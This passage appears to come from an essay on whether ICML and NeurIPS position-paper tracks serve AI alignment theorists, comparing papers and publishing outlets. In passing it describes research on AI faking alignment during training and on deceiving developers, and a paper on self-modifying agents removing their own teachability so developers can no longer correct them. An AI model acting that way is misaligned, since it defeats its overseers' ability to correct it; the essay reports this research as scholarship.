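Herrmann and Schmidhuber also wrote the work up as ordinary research in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026). They prove that expected future progress depends exponentially on how recent the last breakthrough was. They also show that assuming objects with short programs are more likely makes expected discovery quadratically higher than another common assumption does. They report that experiments on three kinds of computing system confirm these findings.

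The position paper's title changes one word of the research version's, from "as" to "is", which turns a topic into a claim. The research abstract ends with the experiments and recommends nothing. The ICML abstract ends by calling on the field to rely less on people to create and filter training data, and to develop models that can judge their own potential for insight and artificial environments designed for open-ended learning.

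The mathematics supports some of these recommendations better than others. Past progress is a good guide only under some assumptions about the objects a system will meet, so it makes sense to build environments where those assumptions hold. The case for models that judge themselves is weaker, because a proof that past progress carries information doesn't show that a neural network could learn to use that information, and no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

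Other formal papers entered the ICML track in the same way. Eitan Wagner, Elisha Rosensweig and Omri Abend argue that everyday language should not fully replace programming languages. They prove that once a task is specific enough, describing it in ordinary words takes more effort than writing a formal specification. They therefore recommend systems that let people move between the two.

NeurIPS might be less receptive, because a paper with new proofs and experiments may clearly meet the main track's criteria. The authors would have to explain in their rationale why the recommendation is the main contribution and the theorem only supports it.

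### The other theoretical papers at ICML

On a strict reading, three of ICML's 215 position papers in 2026 (1.4%) are theoretical alignment research, including the paper by Jha and colleagues. A looser count could add four papers that contain substantial conceptual work, for a total of seven (3.3%). The four papers' topics are what counts as a genuine human preference, AI systems that reason as their users do, the ways AI can deceive its developers, and safety measures that develop along with AI.

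In "Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One", Charles Wang, Keir Dorchen and Peter Jin argue that developers of self-modifying agents focus too much on whether an agent behaves well now and too little on whether they will still be able to teach it later. An agent might rewrite itself to score higher on its current tasks and remove parts that it needs for learning new ones. It may still obey every existing rule, but when its developers discover that a rule was wrong, they can no longer correct the agent. The authors want developers to enforce "learnability floors", minimum levels of teachability that no self-modification may breach.

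The position paper builds on an earlier paper by Wang and colleagues that formalised a conflict between usefulness and learning, so it could concentrate on what developers should do about the conflict. This is a practical way for theorists to use the track, because reviewers can look up the formal work elsewhere.

"Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative", by Rakshit Trivedi and four co-authors, argues that a future system could be excellent at solving fixed problems and still fail to cooperate, because cooperation depends on how all the parties respond to one another. Researchers usually train an agent as if the world around it will stay the same, but after release, people and other agents adapt to it. For example, a navigation app that sends every driver down the same quiet street soon makes that street busy. The authors want researchers to train and test AI among others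 that adapt.

The title goes further than this argument. A system that can't guarantee cooperation might still be likely to cooperate. A critic could also object that a superintelligence would learn to predict how others adapt, even if its designers hadn't trained it to. The paper would need to show why training in a fixed world prevents this, or at least makes it difficult.

Without figures on submissions, it is impossible to tell whether theorists rarely submit or whether reviewers turn them down.

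### Long arguments in eight pages

A page limit may restrict arguments about future AI more than mathematical ones. A mathematician can state a theorem in the main text and put the proof in an appendix, because readers can follow the argument without checking every line. An argument about future AI may have no part that can go in an appendix, because readers who doubt one premise need to see its defence before they can accept the next.

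If the introduction, alternative views and call to action take up three of ICML's eight pages, a ten-step argument has half a page for each step. Long arguments also need particularly good support. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%.

Authors outside the conferences use much more space. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on whether AI systems might pretend to be aligned during training, which Jha and colleagues cite, is well over 100 pages long. They also cite a 2025 article by Atoosa Kasirzadeh on two types of existential risk, which takes up 29 pages in *Philosophical Studies*, though its pages hold fewer words than ICML's.

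An author could publish the whole argument elsewhere and defend only its most disputed step in a position paper. That would let reviewers concentrate on one step. But a reader who doubts the other steps would have to find the longer version, which arXiv might refuse to post if its moderators considered it a position paper too.

### Other places to publish

The position tracks compete with several other outlets, including the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), whose reviewers judge whether a paper's claims have adequate support and would interest some of its readers. A result doesn't have to be important to the whole field, so TMLR suits a careful definition or a modest theorem. The table compares the main options. Its last column is a rough judgment, since credit varies between departments and employers.

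| Outlet | Readers who assess the work | Length | Permanent publication | Academic credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position track | Machine learning researchers, not necessarily alignment theorists | 8 or 9 pages | Yes | High, but some employers may discount papers without new results |
| Main track | Machine learning researchers, including some who can check proofs | 8 or 9 pages, with proofs in an appendix | Yes | Highest in machine learning |
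| TMLR | Machine learning researchers chosen for the paper | Usually up to 12 pages, but longer papers are possible | Yes | Good in machine learning |
| Philosophy journal | Philosophers, who may know little about machine learning | Often more than 20 pages | Yes | High in philosophy, lower in machine learning |
| Specialist workshop | Researchers in the same subfield | Usually short | Usually not | Low |
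| Alignment Forum | Alignment researchers, who comment in public | No fixed limit | Public, but not a formal publication | Little |

No outlet combines expert readers, unlimited space and high academic credit. A theorist who mainly wants criticism from specialists can use the Alignment Forum, while one who needs a job in a computer science department has more reason to choose a conference.

Theorists' publishing habits are easier to trace than the reasons for them. When Jha and colleagues describe the worry about AI takeover, they cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Paul Christiano's LessWrong post "What failure looks like", an Alignment Forum post by Ajeya Cotra and several preprints. The cited authors made influential arguments without using a conference position track, and most of them wrote before one existed.

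Conceptual work on alignment has also appeared at other conferences. ICLR's main track accepted "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" in 2024, although much of that paper is an argument about future systems. "Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment" (2026), which carries AAAI's copyright notice, examines what 94 alignment papers assume human values to be, and is meant to challenge those assumptions before they become fixed. Its critique is conceptual, but the analysis of those papers gave reviewers evidence they could check.

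### Whether this amounts to a home

The case for calling the tracks a home is that theorists have been able to publish and find readers there. Jha took an idea from the Alignment Forum to the proceedings of a leading conference in two years, without having to add an experiment. Reviewers at ICML don't have to agree with a paper or know who wrote it, which should help a theorist with an unpopular view and no reputation. Großmann's critique cites at least three of ICML's 2026 position papers, so other people working on the concept of alignment are reading them.

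The tracks publish the implications of theory more readily than theory itself. A researcher who has clarified a concept but doesn't yet know what anyone should do about it has nothing to submit. This could push theorists to attach recommendations that their analysis barely supports. Several of Jha and colleagues' recommendations are fairly mild requests for clearer language, which suit their evidence but might look weak under ICML's criterion for calls to action.

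Three papers in a year are also too few to sustain a debate. ICML in 2026 had far more position papers on how to test AI models than on what alignment means. Some researchers who published in its track seem to think that speculative work still lacks a place, despite the existing tracks. In "There are futures that benchmark-driven AI cannot see", Sobhan Lotfi and 11 co-authors argue that the field discards ideas that do badly on current measures, although some of these might later prove essential for making AI safe. They ask for "protected venues" for work that can't be compared by such measures.

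For now, the tracks are more a place for theorists to address the rest of machine learning than a home for their research. The separate reviewer pools that Jha and colleagues recommend could change that, because a reviewer who takes "alignment" to mean following instructions may see little point in a paper about the goals of a future superintelligence. NeurIPS already lets authors name their methods, and could also ask alignment authors which meaning of the word they intend.

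However, if separate pools meant that only people worried about takeover reviewed papers about it, they might let through assumptions they all share. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller which found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite their own side. A conference could assign two reviewers who know the theory to check the reasoning, and one who doubts its premises to say whether the paper gives an outsider any reason to accept its argument.
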